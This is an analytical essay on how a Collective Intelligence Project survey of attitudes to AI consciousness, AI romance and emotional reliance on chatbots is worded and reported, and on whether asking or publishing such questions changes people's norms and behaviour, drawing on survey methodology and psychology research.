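Words can convey more than they state in at least two ways. A question can presuppose something, or take it for granted. Anyone who answers "When did you stop smoking?" with a date accepts that they used to smoke. A statement can also imply something that listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words, which philosophers call an implicature. Survey respondents make such inferences too. Neblo and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people how happy they are and then how satisfied they are. Respondents assume that the researchers wouldn't ask the same thing twice, so they look for a difference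 between the two words.

CIP followed its question about consciousness by asking what the AI had said or done that "gave you the impression that it understood your emotions or seemed conscious". This presupposes that the respondent had such an impression, though not that the impression was correct. The question is harmless if CIP asked only people who had already reported that impression, but Agnew doesn't specify who received it.

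Agnew lists five answers to the question, with the number of participants who agreed with each. The most common were that the AI slowly changed its tone (49 people) and that it gave the feedback the person expected (45). The others were that it said it understood human feelings (39), that it selected the tasks the person needed (38), and that it understood exactly what the person meant and made great suggestions (34). Most of these answers describe a helpful or perceptive assistant and none plainly describes a conscious mind, but Agnew's heading for the result is "One third of people have considered that AI might be conscious".

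The heading leaves out the "understanding" half of CIP's combined question. The word "considered" also makes a passing impression sound more like a conclusion people took seriously. Agnew goes further in the text below, calling respondents who reported the impression "believers" and the rest "skeptics".

This passage has the clearest slant in the post. Agnew gives the believers a "cultural divergence" score of 0.239 and the sceptics 0.327, and speculates that this experience may vary less between cultures among people who are "open to it". Calling people open to something is usually a compliment, and here it implies that the sceptics are missing something. Agnew also reports that believers cited personal experiences while sceptics tended to give categorical rejections, which makes the sceptics sound dogmatic, even though people who have never had an experience can't cite one. The believers'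 lower score could also have a more ordinary explanation, such as enthusiastic AI users being alike wherever they live. Agnew doesn't explain whether a difference of 0.088 is large.

Agnew also gives a stronger hint about the machines themselves, writing that the features people say would convince them that an AI is conscious are "all largely already present in frontier models" (the most advanced ones). One is that the AI discusses its own goals or motivations, which 49.5% of respondents found at least somewhat convincing. About half were unconvinced by that feature, and no respondent said that these features together would be enough, but a reader might still conclude that today's AI meets the public's test for consciousness.

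On romance, Agnew's key phrase is "surprisingly open to digital intimacy". A result is surprising only compared with some expectation, and Agnew doesn't give one. Someone who expected 2% would find 17% high, while a reader of technology news might have expected more. "Open" again sounds favourable. Agnew also rounds the share up, writing "nearly 1 in 5" for a figure that is almost exactly one in six.

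A writer can say "The public is surprisingly open to digital intimacy, and we think this is a mistake" without contradiction, but can't coherently say "We recommend digital intimacy, and we think it is a mistake." Agnew's phrase therefore doesn't state approval. At most it suggests approval weakly, because people also describe dangers as surprisingly popular. The post conveys fascination and a liking for open-mindedness, but reading it as a recommendation to date a chatbot would be a stretch.

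### The same figures in other words

The table below shows three findings reworded in neutral terms and with the opposite slant. All the rewordings are consistent with CIP's numbers.

| CIP's wording | Neutral version | Opposite slant |
|---|---|---|
| "One third of people have considered that AI might be conscious" | 36% of respondents said an AI had at some point seemed conscious or understanding, and 64% said this had never happened | Nearly two-thirds of people have never felt that an AI understood them, let alone that it was conscious |
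| "surprisingly open to digital intimacy" | 17% of respondents called romance with an AI acceptable | Fewer than one in five people can bring themselves to accept AI romance |
| "More than 1 in 10 would personally consider it" | 11% said they would consider a romance with an AI if the technology became advanced enough | Even if AI improves greatly, barely one person in ten would consider dating it |

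The neutral versions are longer, mainly because they keep conditions that headlines leave out. The condition in the last row is especially important. Agnew includes it in the full sentence, but a summary that drops it turns a guess about future technology into a willingness to date today's chatbots. The neutral versions are also duller, which may be why organisations that want attention for their research rarely use them.

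Other researchers have used plain wording. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 27% of American internet users have social interactions with chatbots, and left readers to decide whether 27% is a lot.

Slanted language can also work against AI companionship, and people with AI partners might reasonably complain about it. A researcher who asks how to treat "dependence" on AI partners has already classified the relationship as a disorder. A study of how to regulate such relationships likewise assumes that they may need regulating. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the researchers did. It would be fair if they counted hours spent with an AI partner as a symptom without checking whether the user was any worse off, but not if they followed users for a year and found that they had become lonelier. CIP's critics, who object from the other side, should apply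 the same test, because an unwelcome result isn't evidence of bias.

### What respondents do with their answers

Neblo and colleagues emphasise that survey respondents are speakers too, not only CIP. They argue that researchers too often treat a survey like a police radar gun measuring a car's speed. A survey is closer to a very restricted conversation in which one side writes all the questions and possible answers. Respondents can still use those answers to do things other than report what they believe.

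Republican leaders in the United States criticised postal voting during the 2020 election. Some Republican respondents later said they had voted in person, although official records showed they had voted by mail. Neblo and colleagues interpret this as a display of loyalty. Surveys also overestimate turnout, partly because the people who care most about seeming to be good citizens claim to have voted when they haven't. Other respondents give absurd answers for fun, which makes rare beliefs and characteristics look more common than they are.

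These habits could distort CIP's figures in either direction. People who are ashamed of confiding in a chatbot may deny it, while others may exaggerate to seem modern. Joke answers matter most when the true share is small. If three respondents in a hundred said as a joke that they would consider an AI romance, they would make up more than a quarter of the 11% CIP reported.

Neblo and colleagues recommend making clear what kind of answer a question calls for. Their five example questions about immigration are easy to adapt to AI romance. Researchers could ask what people personally believe about it, what view they would defend in public, what most people like them think, how they would vote on a law about it, or what their country should do. A libertarian who finds AI romance sad might give a different answer to each. Respondents could take CIP's word "acceptable" in several of these senses.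 Researchers could also ask respondents afterwards what they thought the question was for, and whether they were mainly reporting a view or trying to accomplish something else.

The paper's argument about how norms change is the part most relevant to CIP's critics. People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone breaks it. When people see others tolerate a violation, they expect less disapproval, and the norm weakens. Neblo and colleagues suggest that survey respondents who tolerate a violation contribute to this process, because their answers give others reason to think the violation might be acceptable.

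This argument has a gap. Respondents to an online survey answer in private, so any signal would have to come from CIP when it publishes the total. It is also unclear what the signal would be, because a reader who learns that 17% accept AI romance also learns that most people didn't say they accept it. Neblo and colleagues offer the argument as a theory of the role of surveys in politics and don't test whether published results have shifted any norm. They ask but don't answer what researchers owe the public when they announce that "40% of Americans believe X", knowing that some of the 40% were expressing loyalty instead of belief.

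### Opinions that exist because someone asked

Surveys might also create some of the opinions they report. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued something like this in a 1972 lecture. In the published version, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), he challenges three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

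Bourdieu's evidence on the choice of questions came from a study of French surveys about education. Polling institutes had asked fewer than 20 questions about it between 1960 and 1963, but more than 200 after the student revolt of May 1968. They often asked whether politics should enter secondary schools and rarely whether teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that the polls reflected the worries of people in power. Something similar may be true of AI companionship. Nobody asked the public about AI romance in 1990, and asking about it now suggests that it has become a current issue, whatever the answers are and even when the question is worded neutrally, as in the table's neutral versions.

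Bourdieu was also interested in people who don't answer. Suppose that 20% support a government, 50% oppose it and 30% don't reply. If the pollster leaves out the 30%, support rises to 29% and opposition to 71%, and everyone appears to have an opinion. In CIP's result on consciousness, 36.3% had experienced an AI as conscious or understanding and 63.7% never had. These figures add up to 100%, so nobody is counted as unsure, although people could easily be unsure whether a machine has ever seemed conscious to them. Either CIP didn't offer "unsure" as an answer or it left the people who chose it out of the result.

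In "Public Opinion Does Not Exist", Bourdieu accepted that people have views but argued that public opinion doesn't exist in the form pollsters assume, as a sum of separate opinions of equal weight. He thought that some organised groups had worked-out positions, while many other people had inclinations they had never put into words. Polls hide this difference. They also let politicians claim that public opinion is on their side, as they once claimed God was.

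In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse discussed surveys that had asked the same people the same questions several years apart. On some issues the answers changed so erratically that Converse suspected many people had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. *Polling, Power and Legitimacy* (Griessl, 2023) describes two experiments from 1980 that produced them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about a bill before the US Congress so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of it, and 25–30% of respondents gave an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "public affairs act" they had invented, and a similar share gave an opinion.

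Not all these answers are noise. According to Neblo and colleagues, Schuman and Presser noticed that many respondents had guessed what general issue the obscure bill was about and gave their view on that. Someone who has never thought about conscious machines might likewise answer CIP's question from a general feeling that technology is impressive, or from a religious belief about souls. The answer would then reveal something real about the person, though the heading would not describe it quite accurately.

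Opinions that people make up on the spot are easy to sway. Griessl gives an example from May 2009, when the polling company ComRes asked British people whether Britain should remain a full member of the European Union, and 55% agreed. ComRes also asked whether Britain should leave but keep close trading links, and 55% agreed with that too. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in ten agreed with both. A newspaper could have used the poll to report a majority for either side.

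Drew Linzer, a pollster whom Griessl interviewed, concluded that for many attitudes "there is no truth" that an ideal question could reveal. That seems right for someone who first thinks about AI romance halfway through a survey, but it isn't right for someone who has lived with an AI partner for two years, or whose spouse has. A single percentage mixes these people, and CIP could separate them by asking how much thought respondents had already given the matter.

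### What a survey about farm animals takes for granted

The British sociologist John Law thinks surveys shape reality in a less obvious way. In *Seeing Like a Survey* (2009), he considers the claim that research methods help produce the realities they depict. His test case is a 2007 Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion surveys, on farm animal welfare. Law, Ruppert and Savage (2011) go through the example in three steps in *The Double Social Life of Methods*.

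Europeans gave an average score of 7.8 on a scale of 1 to 10 for how much farm animal welfare mattered to them, but far fewer said they thought about it when buying meat. Law and colleagues accept that these findings are discoveries about the world, and say it would be stupid to treat them as self-fulfilling prophecies.

A questionnaire also makes assumptions about the people who answer it. Researchers who phone people to ask about their attitudes have to assume that people have attitudes and that these last longer than the call. Asking about shopping assumes that respondents make choices. Asking about labels assumes that they are rational, since better information might change what they buy, and the subject as a whole assumes that they have a conscience. The researchers need not believe any of this explicitly, because the assumptions are built into the questionnaire.

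Finally, the survey treats a nation as a collection of separate individuals whose answers can be added up, and Europe as the total of 27 such collections. Anyone who reads the results pictures Europe, at least for a moment, as a population of consumers with opinions about pigs, even though no official had to declare that it is one. Law calls such background assumptions "collateral realities" because researchers reproduce them while working on something else.

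Law and colleagues say they aren't attacking surveys, since every method makes assumptions of this kind. Focus groups, for example, assume that people work out their views with other people. Evans and Miele, in *Enacting public understandings*, used 48 focus groups in seven European countries to study the same subject, farm animal welfare. They chose to study how people's understanding was closely connected to everyday activities such as shopping for food, rather than try to capture a fixed public opinion.

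The assumptions still affect what researchers miss. Law and colleagues describe a survey of cultural tastes in which many respondents seemed to do very little. Interviews showed that these people were often heavily involved with family and neighbours in ways the questionnaire didn't record. CIP's results could have a similar blind spot. Someone who confides in a chatbot every week might also talk to a sister every evening, but the percentage alone would make them look as if they had replaced human company.

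The same three steps apply to CIP's work. Its findings are the percentages. It assumes a person who has a private attitude to AI and can judge alone, in half an hour online, what is acceptable. It also assumes a group, "the global public", which Agnew treats as a single body that is surprisingly open to something. This suggests a different criticism of CIP's surveys. If they implicitly promote anything, it is less likely to be AI romance than the idea that humanity has an opinion about AI and that a sample of a thousand people can express it.

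Law and colleagues move too quickly from what a survey assumes to what it causes. They show convincingly that the Eurobarometer treats Europeans as ethical shoppers, but not that it made any European more of one.

### When people grow into a category

The philosopher Ian Hacking described one way that classifying people can change them, which he called a looping effect. Some people think or behave differently after learning how experts have classified them. Experts may then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people, which can start the process again. This doesn't happen with most things that scientists classify, and Ortmann gives the example that calling Pluto a planet has no effect on Pluto.

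Law and colleagues give an example from Evelyn Ruppert's study of the Canadian census. For a century the census didn't recognise "Canadian" as an ethnic origin, and its officials discouraged people from giving it. Many wrote it in anyway, and in 1971 the statistics office first reported their number, which was over 71,000. In 1986, when people could give several origins, 0.5% of respondents wrote "Canadian". The share was 4% in 1991. The office then added "Canadian" to the listed answers, and the share reached 31% in 1996.

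Ruppert argues that the category helped to create a new kind of person, the ethnic Canadian. But the census figures alone can't show this. Political campaigns and growing national feeling may also have played a part. The jump from 4% to 31% when the new option appeared on the list could also mean that people found it easier to choose, and some may have thought of themselves as ethnically Canadian all along. To show a looping effect, researchers would need evidence of the new identity outside the census, such as in the groups people joined or how they described themselves to their children.

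Labels for AI companionship could produce looping. If researchers and journalists keep writing about "believers" in AI consciousness, or about people in "human–AI relationships", some users may recognise themselves and begin to use the label. They might find each other online, defend their way of life and answer the next survey more confidently. It is unclear how much surveys would contribute to this, because chatbot companies, novels and films also provide labels and reach more people than CIP's blog does.

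### Formulas, promises and ordinary causes

Performativity is the capacity of a description to help bring about what it describes. The best-known example, from economic sociology, is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for the price of an option, which is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. Traders on American options markets began using the model in the 1970s, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that their reliance on it moved actual prices closer to the ones it predicted.

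MacKenzie distinguished several grades, which Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes in full. They are about economics, but they adapt easily to surveys of AI:

| Grade | In economics | For a survey about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the economy use a theory, model or set of data | A journalist or developer uses the 17% figure |
| Effective | The use affects the economy | The use changes what someone believes or does |
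| Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | The use makes the economy more like the description | People become more like the survey's account of them |
| Counterperformative | The use makes the economy less like the description | People become less like the survey's account of them |

Critics of CIP often seem to infer the third row of this table from the first. People certainly use CIP's figures, since journalists have reported them. But that doesn't show that the figures have changed anyone's behaviour, let alone in the direction described. Ortmann objects that the line between the first two grades is blurry in economics, because traders who adopt a new formula are part of the market and so have already changed it. The line is clearer with surveys, because a journalist can quote the 17% figure without changing any reader's mind.

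Publishing a survey can also make one description of the public less accurate and another more accurate. Suppose that publicity about CIP's 17% figure made AI romance seem more normal, and acceptance rose to 25%. The figure would then be less accurate, while the statement that the public is "surprisingly open" would be more accurate. By MacKenzie's definitions, the same report would be both counterperformative and Barnesian.

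Mäki thinks sociologists should not call any of this performativity. When someone says "I apologize" in the right circumstances, the words are the apology rather than a cause of it. Stating an economic model doesn't create a market in this way. People first have to learn about the model, believe it, persuade others and trade on it, and these are all ordinary causes and effects. A promise is also complete once someone has made it, whereas prices only moved nearer to the formula. Mäki concludes that the sociologists have taken Austin's word for what people do *in* speaking and applied it to what they later bring about *by* speaking.

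Guala (2016) defends the sociologists. On this view, even a wedding works mainly by coordinating beliefs, because each guest then expects everyone else to treat the couple as married. A formula that all traders know about can coordinate expectations in the same way.

Both have a point about norms. A norm against AI romance consists partly of people's expectations about what others will disapprove of, so a change in those expectations is itself a change in the norm. But a published survey would have to cause that change by reaching people and convincing them. Mäki's distinction is therefore the more useful one for judging CIP, whatever we call the effect. The fact that people can do things with words is not enough to show that a survey changed a norm, which would take causal evidence.

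According to a heading in Agnew's post, a third of people have considered that AI might be conscious. But it is hard to answer a question about whether an AI has ever seemed conscious without at least briefly considering the possibility. Nearly all of the 1,023 respondents had therefore probably considered it by the end of the survey, before anyone read the post. Ortmann would call this reflexive performativity, because asking the question affects whether the statement is true. The effect is also trivial, and it shows how easy it is to find performativity if any effect counts.

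### Testing the idea on questions about sentience

A survey about AI sentience is a good test case because many respondents may never have thought about the subject. In its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute asks adults in the United States whether any existing AI is sentient. In 2023, about one in five said yes.

If Converse's worry applies, many of that fifth would give a different answer a few months later. If Bourdieu is right, some of them answered a different question, perhaps whether AI is clever. Law would point out that the question presupposes that ordinary people can have a view on sentience, and that a nation's view is the sum of individual views. Hacking's theory predicts that some respondents will start to think of themselves as people who believe in AI sentience, and will act accordingly.

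A rise in the figure between rounds would not show that the survey caused it. AIMS also ran in 2021, and ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, giving millions of people their first fluent conversation with a machine. If each round recruits new people, the earlier questions could have influenced the later answers only through publicity, which few respondents are likely to have seen.

To test whether asking has an effect, researchers could randomly assign some people to answer the sentience questions and others to answer questions on an unrelated topic, such as public transport. A month later, a different team would ask both groups about AI in an apparently unrelated survey. The delay and the change of team matter because respondents who said yes the first time might otherwise repeat it only to avoid contradicting themselves. If 20% of the transport group thought that some AI was sentient,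 researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the figure were 25% in the sentience group.

Testing the effect of publishing a survey result would require a separate experiment. One group would read a slanted report of the result, another a neutral report and a third something irrelevant. The researchers would then measure what the readers believe about AI, what they think other people believe, and how they use chatbots over the following weeks. If the slanted and neutral reports had the same effect, the number itself would be causing it, and critics of CIP's adjectives would be worrying about the wrong thing. If only the slanted report had an effect, CIP could fix the problem by rewriting its headings.

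## Whether asking people, or telling them what others do, changes behaviour

Psychologists have tested both on other behaviours. In some trials, researchers ask a random half of the participants about a habit and later check whether that half does it more. In others, they tell people how common a habit is and check whether their behaviour changes. The habits range from flossing to stealing fossil wood, so applying the results to AI companionship takes some guesswork.

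### The drug-use question

The question–behaviour effect is a change in people's behaviour caused merely by asking them about it. In 2006, Patti Williams, Lauren Block and Gavan Fitzsimons reported that the effect extends to bad habits. They asked 85 college students how likely they were to use illegal drugs in the next two months, and asked another 82 how likely they were to exercise. Two months later, the students asked about drugs reported using them 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.07 times for those asked about exercise.

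Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick (2007) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering the impact of behavior prediction questions on illegal drug use* and found the result much weaker. Williams and colleagues had miscalculated their statistics. With the correct calculation, a difference this large would turn up about 9% of the time even if the question had no effect, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A similar claim about exercise also failed. Two students in the drug-question group each reported using drugs 50 times, making up 100 of the group's 238 reported uses. Without them, the group's average falls to 1.66, and none of the 13 statistical tests that Schneider and colleagues tried shows a significant difference.

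Dropping awkward participants is a risky practice, and using drugs 50 times in 60 days is believable for someone who regularly smokes cannabis. But even with the two students included, there are reasons to doubt that the question increased drug use. In a study of this size, there is about a one in four chance that two heavy users would both land in the drug-question group. The share of students who used any drugs was also almost identical, at 27.1% in the drug-question group and 26.8% in the other, so there is no sign that the question led non-users to start.

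Fitzsimons, Joseph Nunes and Williams produced better evidence in 2007, in two experiments that recorded what students did and not just what they said they did. Students who had answered a question about skipping class missed an average of 3.78 classes over the semester, compared with 2.95 for the rest. In the other experiment, 76.6% of students who had answered a question about getting distracted from their studies signed up for four film screenings in a single week, compared with 53.1% of the control group. The researchers think the effect occurs when people privately like something that society frowns on. That could describe someone curious about AI romance, so critics who think CIP's questions do harm would do better to cite these experiments than the one on drugs.

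### What the pooled trials found

A single experiment can mislead, so researchers combine many of them in a meta-analysis. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants. They put every result on the same scale:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *SD*

*M*₁ is the average behaviour of people who answered the question, *M*₀ is the average for those who didn't, and *SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The pooled effect was 0.24, which most researchers would call small.

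The effect was weaker outside the laboratory (0.17, compared with 0.38 inside) and weaker among non-students (0.12, compared with 0.31 for students). It also faded with time. CIP's participants answer from home and most are probably not students, so these results suggest a small effect on them. However, studies that paid participants found larger effects, and Prolific pays its members.

Asking about risky or undesirable behaviours did not encourage them on average. The average effect across 18 tests was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13. Results varied widely between tests, so the average may combine real increases with real decreases.

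Wood and colleagues also found that asking people to predict their behaviour had more effect (0.29) than asking what they intended to do (0.12). Some of the Collective Intelligence Project's questions asked for predictions. The project reports that more than one in five participants said they would likely come to rely regularly on AI for emotional support if it made them feel better.

These averages are probably too high because of publication bias: journals tend to publish positive results, and researchers tend to leave disappointing ones unpublished. One check, called trim and fill, estimates which small studies with weak results are missing, adds hypothetical ones in their place, and recalculates the average. This added 18 tests and reduced the effect from 0.24 to 0.15.

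In a more recent meta-analysis, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an even smaller effect, 0.06. They too found signs of publication bias. Six of the trials were preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan in advance and could not choose the most favourable analysis later. The effect was −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in those six trials, which had about 59,000 participants, and 0.09 in the other 37.

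Miles and colleagues still consider the effect real, though small and inconsistent, partly because it survived when they kept only the trials at low risk of bias. They accept that publication bias might explain it. The preregistered trials seem more trustworthy, but there are only six, and one trial on bowel cancer screening supplied two-thirds of the participants. Those trials also mostly concerned things that health services want people to do. For drinking, the behaviour in the review closest to a vice, the pooled effect was 0.03 and not significant.

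Some researchers had hoped to encourage vaccination or blood donation by sending people questionnaires about them. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the work of Wood and colleagues, judged the case for doing this in public health to be "currently limited". If a questionnaire can barely get people to attend a health check, it seems unlikely to lead them into a relationship with a chatbot.

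### Asking about suicide

Some doctors have had the same fear about asking patients about suicide. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 103 general practitioners in England, a third of whom believed that questions about suicidal behaviour could bring on thoughts of self-harm.

The main test of whether asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts took place in six high schools in New York State. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, randomly assigned classes, 2,342 students in all, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had answered those questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance (*P* = .49). Among students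 who had previously attempted suicide, those who had answered the questions were less suicidal than those whose survey left them out.

A rough calculation from these percentages gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points. A large increase is therefore very unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a rise of one or two points. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) reports another trial, with 443 British patients who had signs of depression. Two weeks later, those who had answered questions about suicide had slightly lower odds of feeling that life wasn't worth living (odds ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18).

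Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on asking people about suicide, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. But several of the papers evaluated telephone counselling or a prevention programme, and that help could have hidden any harm from the questions. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled the results of 13 articles and also found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues found the same across eight studies comparing people who had and hadn't answered such questions, but they want more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

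The newest study, *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (January 2026), followed 192 younger children, aged 8 to 12, who answered screening questions every week or every month for a year. Their suicidal thoughts did not increase. However, because every child answered the questions, the study cannot show how they would have fared without them.

A study of drug prevention similarly suggests that asking pupils about drug use does not encourage it. Among 2,002 American pupils in the study, those who answered a survey in both fifth and sixth grade were no more likely to report using alcohol, tobacco, inhalants or marijuana in sixth grade than those who first answered it that year.

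This makes it unlikely that CIP harms its participants by asking about AI companions, but it is much weaker evidence that publishing the answers is safe. A nurse who asks a patient about suicide in private does not suggest that suicide is popular, and usually has help to offer. Publicising suicide can be dangerous even if asking about it is safe. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide.

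### Telling people what others do

Publishing results also reaches far more people than asking questions does. CIP's three rounds on emotional support had 3,076 participants. If the effect of 0.06 from the health trials applied to them, weekly use would rise from 42.8% to about 45.5%, or roughly 80 more people across 70 countries. Even the largest pooled estimate, 0.24, would add only about 330 people. CIP could therefore change what a society regards as normal only through its readers.

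Psychologists distinguish two kinds of belief that readers might form. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. For example, most drivers break speed limits at times, and many of them disapprove of speeding.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues including Barrett, Rhoads and Winter compared two kinds of sign at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood. Both kinds asked people not to take wood, but one emphasised how many past visitors had taken it and the other emphasised disapproval of taking it. Cialdini reported in 2003 that visitors stole 7.92% of the specially marked pieces when the sign stressed how common theft was, and 1.67% when it stressed disapproval.

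Both signs opposed theft, so a warning can backfire if readers mainly remember that many people do what it warns against. CIP's second post could have the same effect, because it opens with the share of people who rely on chatbots, even though it calls that reliance a democratic vulnerability. The comparison is limited, because the park's visitors had the wood in front of them and could act on the message within minutes. Someone who reads a blog post about AI companions usually has no such immediate temptation.

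Energy use is a better comparison, since people use energy at home every day. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notes at about 290 Californian households, telling each how its electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut their use by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by about 0.9. *Making food labels social*, which reports an experiment on snack-food labels, calls this increase a "boomerang" effect, because people who were already doing the right thing also moved towards the norm.

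As a remedy, Schultz and colleagues drew faces on some notes, smiling for households below the average and frowning for those above it. The low users mostly stayed low, and the high users still cut back. The faces added an injunctive norm, a signal of approval or disapproval, which the average alone had not conveyed.

The energy study suggests that CIP's figures could change readers' behaviour in either direction. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month might do it more often after learning that 43% do so every week. Someone who does it every day would learn from the same post that 85% of respondents don't, and might cut back. The effect would also depend on whether the figure was higher or lower than the reader had guessed.

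Later studies have been less consistent. Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius reported in 2008 that hotel guests were more likely to reuse towels after reading that most guests did. But *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, which reviews attempts to repeat this, describes a study at an American holiday resort in which the same kind of message failed, despite almost 400 observations for each version. Towel reuse rose only when the researchers told guests both what other guests did and what those guests approved of. *Money doesn’t matter!*, a paper about standby power, cites both the boomerang result and another feedback study that found no significant difference in energy consumption. The boomerang effect is still uncertain enough that *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?* sets out a plan for a systematic review of it.

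People may keep their own opinions even when a message changes what they think is normal. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, participants thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate controlled experiment, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that a favourable ruling was likely, and this changed both their perception of social norms and their personal attitudes.

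The Supreme Court has far more authority and publicity than a research nonprofit, so CIP's effect on attitudes is presumably even smaller. But a change in perceived norms could affect behaviour even if attitudes stay the same. A reader who still finds AI romance sad might decide that other people no longer mind it, and so say nothing when a colleague mentions an AI girlfriend. If enough people keep quiet, the colleague will hear less disapproval.

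### When common starts to look right

Björn Lindström and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments to test whether people judge behaviour to be more acceptable when it is common. The experiments were based on a game in which players could give money to their group or keep it. Participants watched groups in which generosity was either common or rare, then judged individual players. They rated both generous and selfish choices as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when those choices were common. The researchers call this the "common is moral" heuristic. It is an even cruder form of the faulty inference from "people accept it" to "it is acceptable", because it relies on what people do without considering whether they approve.

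*Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* reports a related experiment with written scenarios. Participants found a behaviour more acceptable when more people did it, and the number of people mattered more than how often the behaviour happened. The effect was clearest for behaviours that were neither good nor bad to begin with, and in the main experiment it was statistically significant only for those.

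If the same is true of AI companionship, people who already think it wrong would be hard to sway, while those without a settled view would be easier. Many people probably have no settled view, because the practice is new. A sentence such as "43% of people do this weekly" also tells readers how many different people do something, which is the kind of information that mattered in the experiment. But rating a stranger in a short scenario is very different from accepting a daughter's AI boyfriend, and neither set of experiments shows how long the change in judgement lasts.

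CIP also explains why people turn to chatbots, and explanation might encourage approval in a different way. In *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (1999), Arthur Miller, Anne Gordon and Amy Buddie examined whether explaining terrible acts leads people to condone them, and found some support for the idea. Explanations that stressed a perpetrator's circumstances came across as more forgiving than those that stressed character, and people who had worked out an explanation before judging tended to be more lenient.

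People can be lenient towards someone without approving of what they did. A juror can ask for a light sentence for a starving man who stole bread and still think theft is wrong. Likewise, a reader who learns that someone turned to a chatbot after a bereavement may judge that person less harshly without wanting chatbots to replace friends, which many people would call understanding rather than normalization.

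### Four estimates of one habit

Given the norm experiments, it matters which number readers remember. CIP's headline figure is that 42.8% of people use AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. Other sources from 2025 give much smaller numbers.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, before a trial of chatbots that try to befriend their users. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

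AI companies have also counted how people use their products. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional or personal, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages to OpenAI's chatbot were about relationships and personal reflection.

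| Source | Unit | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | Online panel members in about 70 countries | Emotional support or personal issues, at least weekly | 42.8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, weekly | 8% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | Support, advice, coaching or companionship | 2.9% |
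| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages to ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

Chance can't explain the gap between the first two rows, because the margin of error on CIP's 42.8% is only about six points, even allowing for its small effective sample. Part of the gap comes from who was sampled. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought companionship or support from AI, and an online panel probably contains a lot of heavy users. But if only half of British adults used AI regularly and they accounted for all the weekly companionship use, the 8% would become 16% of regular users, still well short of CIP's figure.

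The questions differed too. CIP's summary mentions "personal issues", which could include asking how to word an awkward email to a landlord. The British question mentioned companionship and social interaction, which people may be less willing to admit to. The 8% may also not include the 4% who use AI this way every day, in which case the British figure comparable to CIP's "at least weekly" is 12%. Country matters as well, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the survey *Use of AI for emotional support* put the British figure at 59%.

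The companies' figures look smallest because they count conversations or messages, while CIP counts people. If 1,000 users each have 15 conversations a week, and 428 of them each have one about their feelings, then 42.8% of people use AI for emotional support weekly, but only 2.9% of the 15,000 conversations are emotional.

A more realistic version uses OpenAI's own numbers. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.9% of those messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, the average user sent about half of one a week. If 43% of users sent them all, each sent little more than one a week, which is hardly relying on ChatGPT for support. If 8% did, each sent about six, enough for a short conversation.

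This suggests that CIP's 42.8% includes a lot of light or loosely defined use, but the companies' figures could also be too low. Someone who asks how to sleep better after a divorce may want comfort, and software that sorts messages by topic could classify the request as health. The figures for Claude and ChatGPT also leave out companionship apps such as Replika. That omission may not matter much, because in the British survey 5% had used AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

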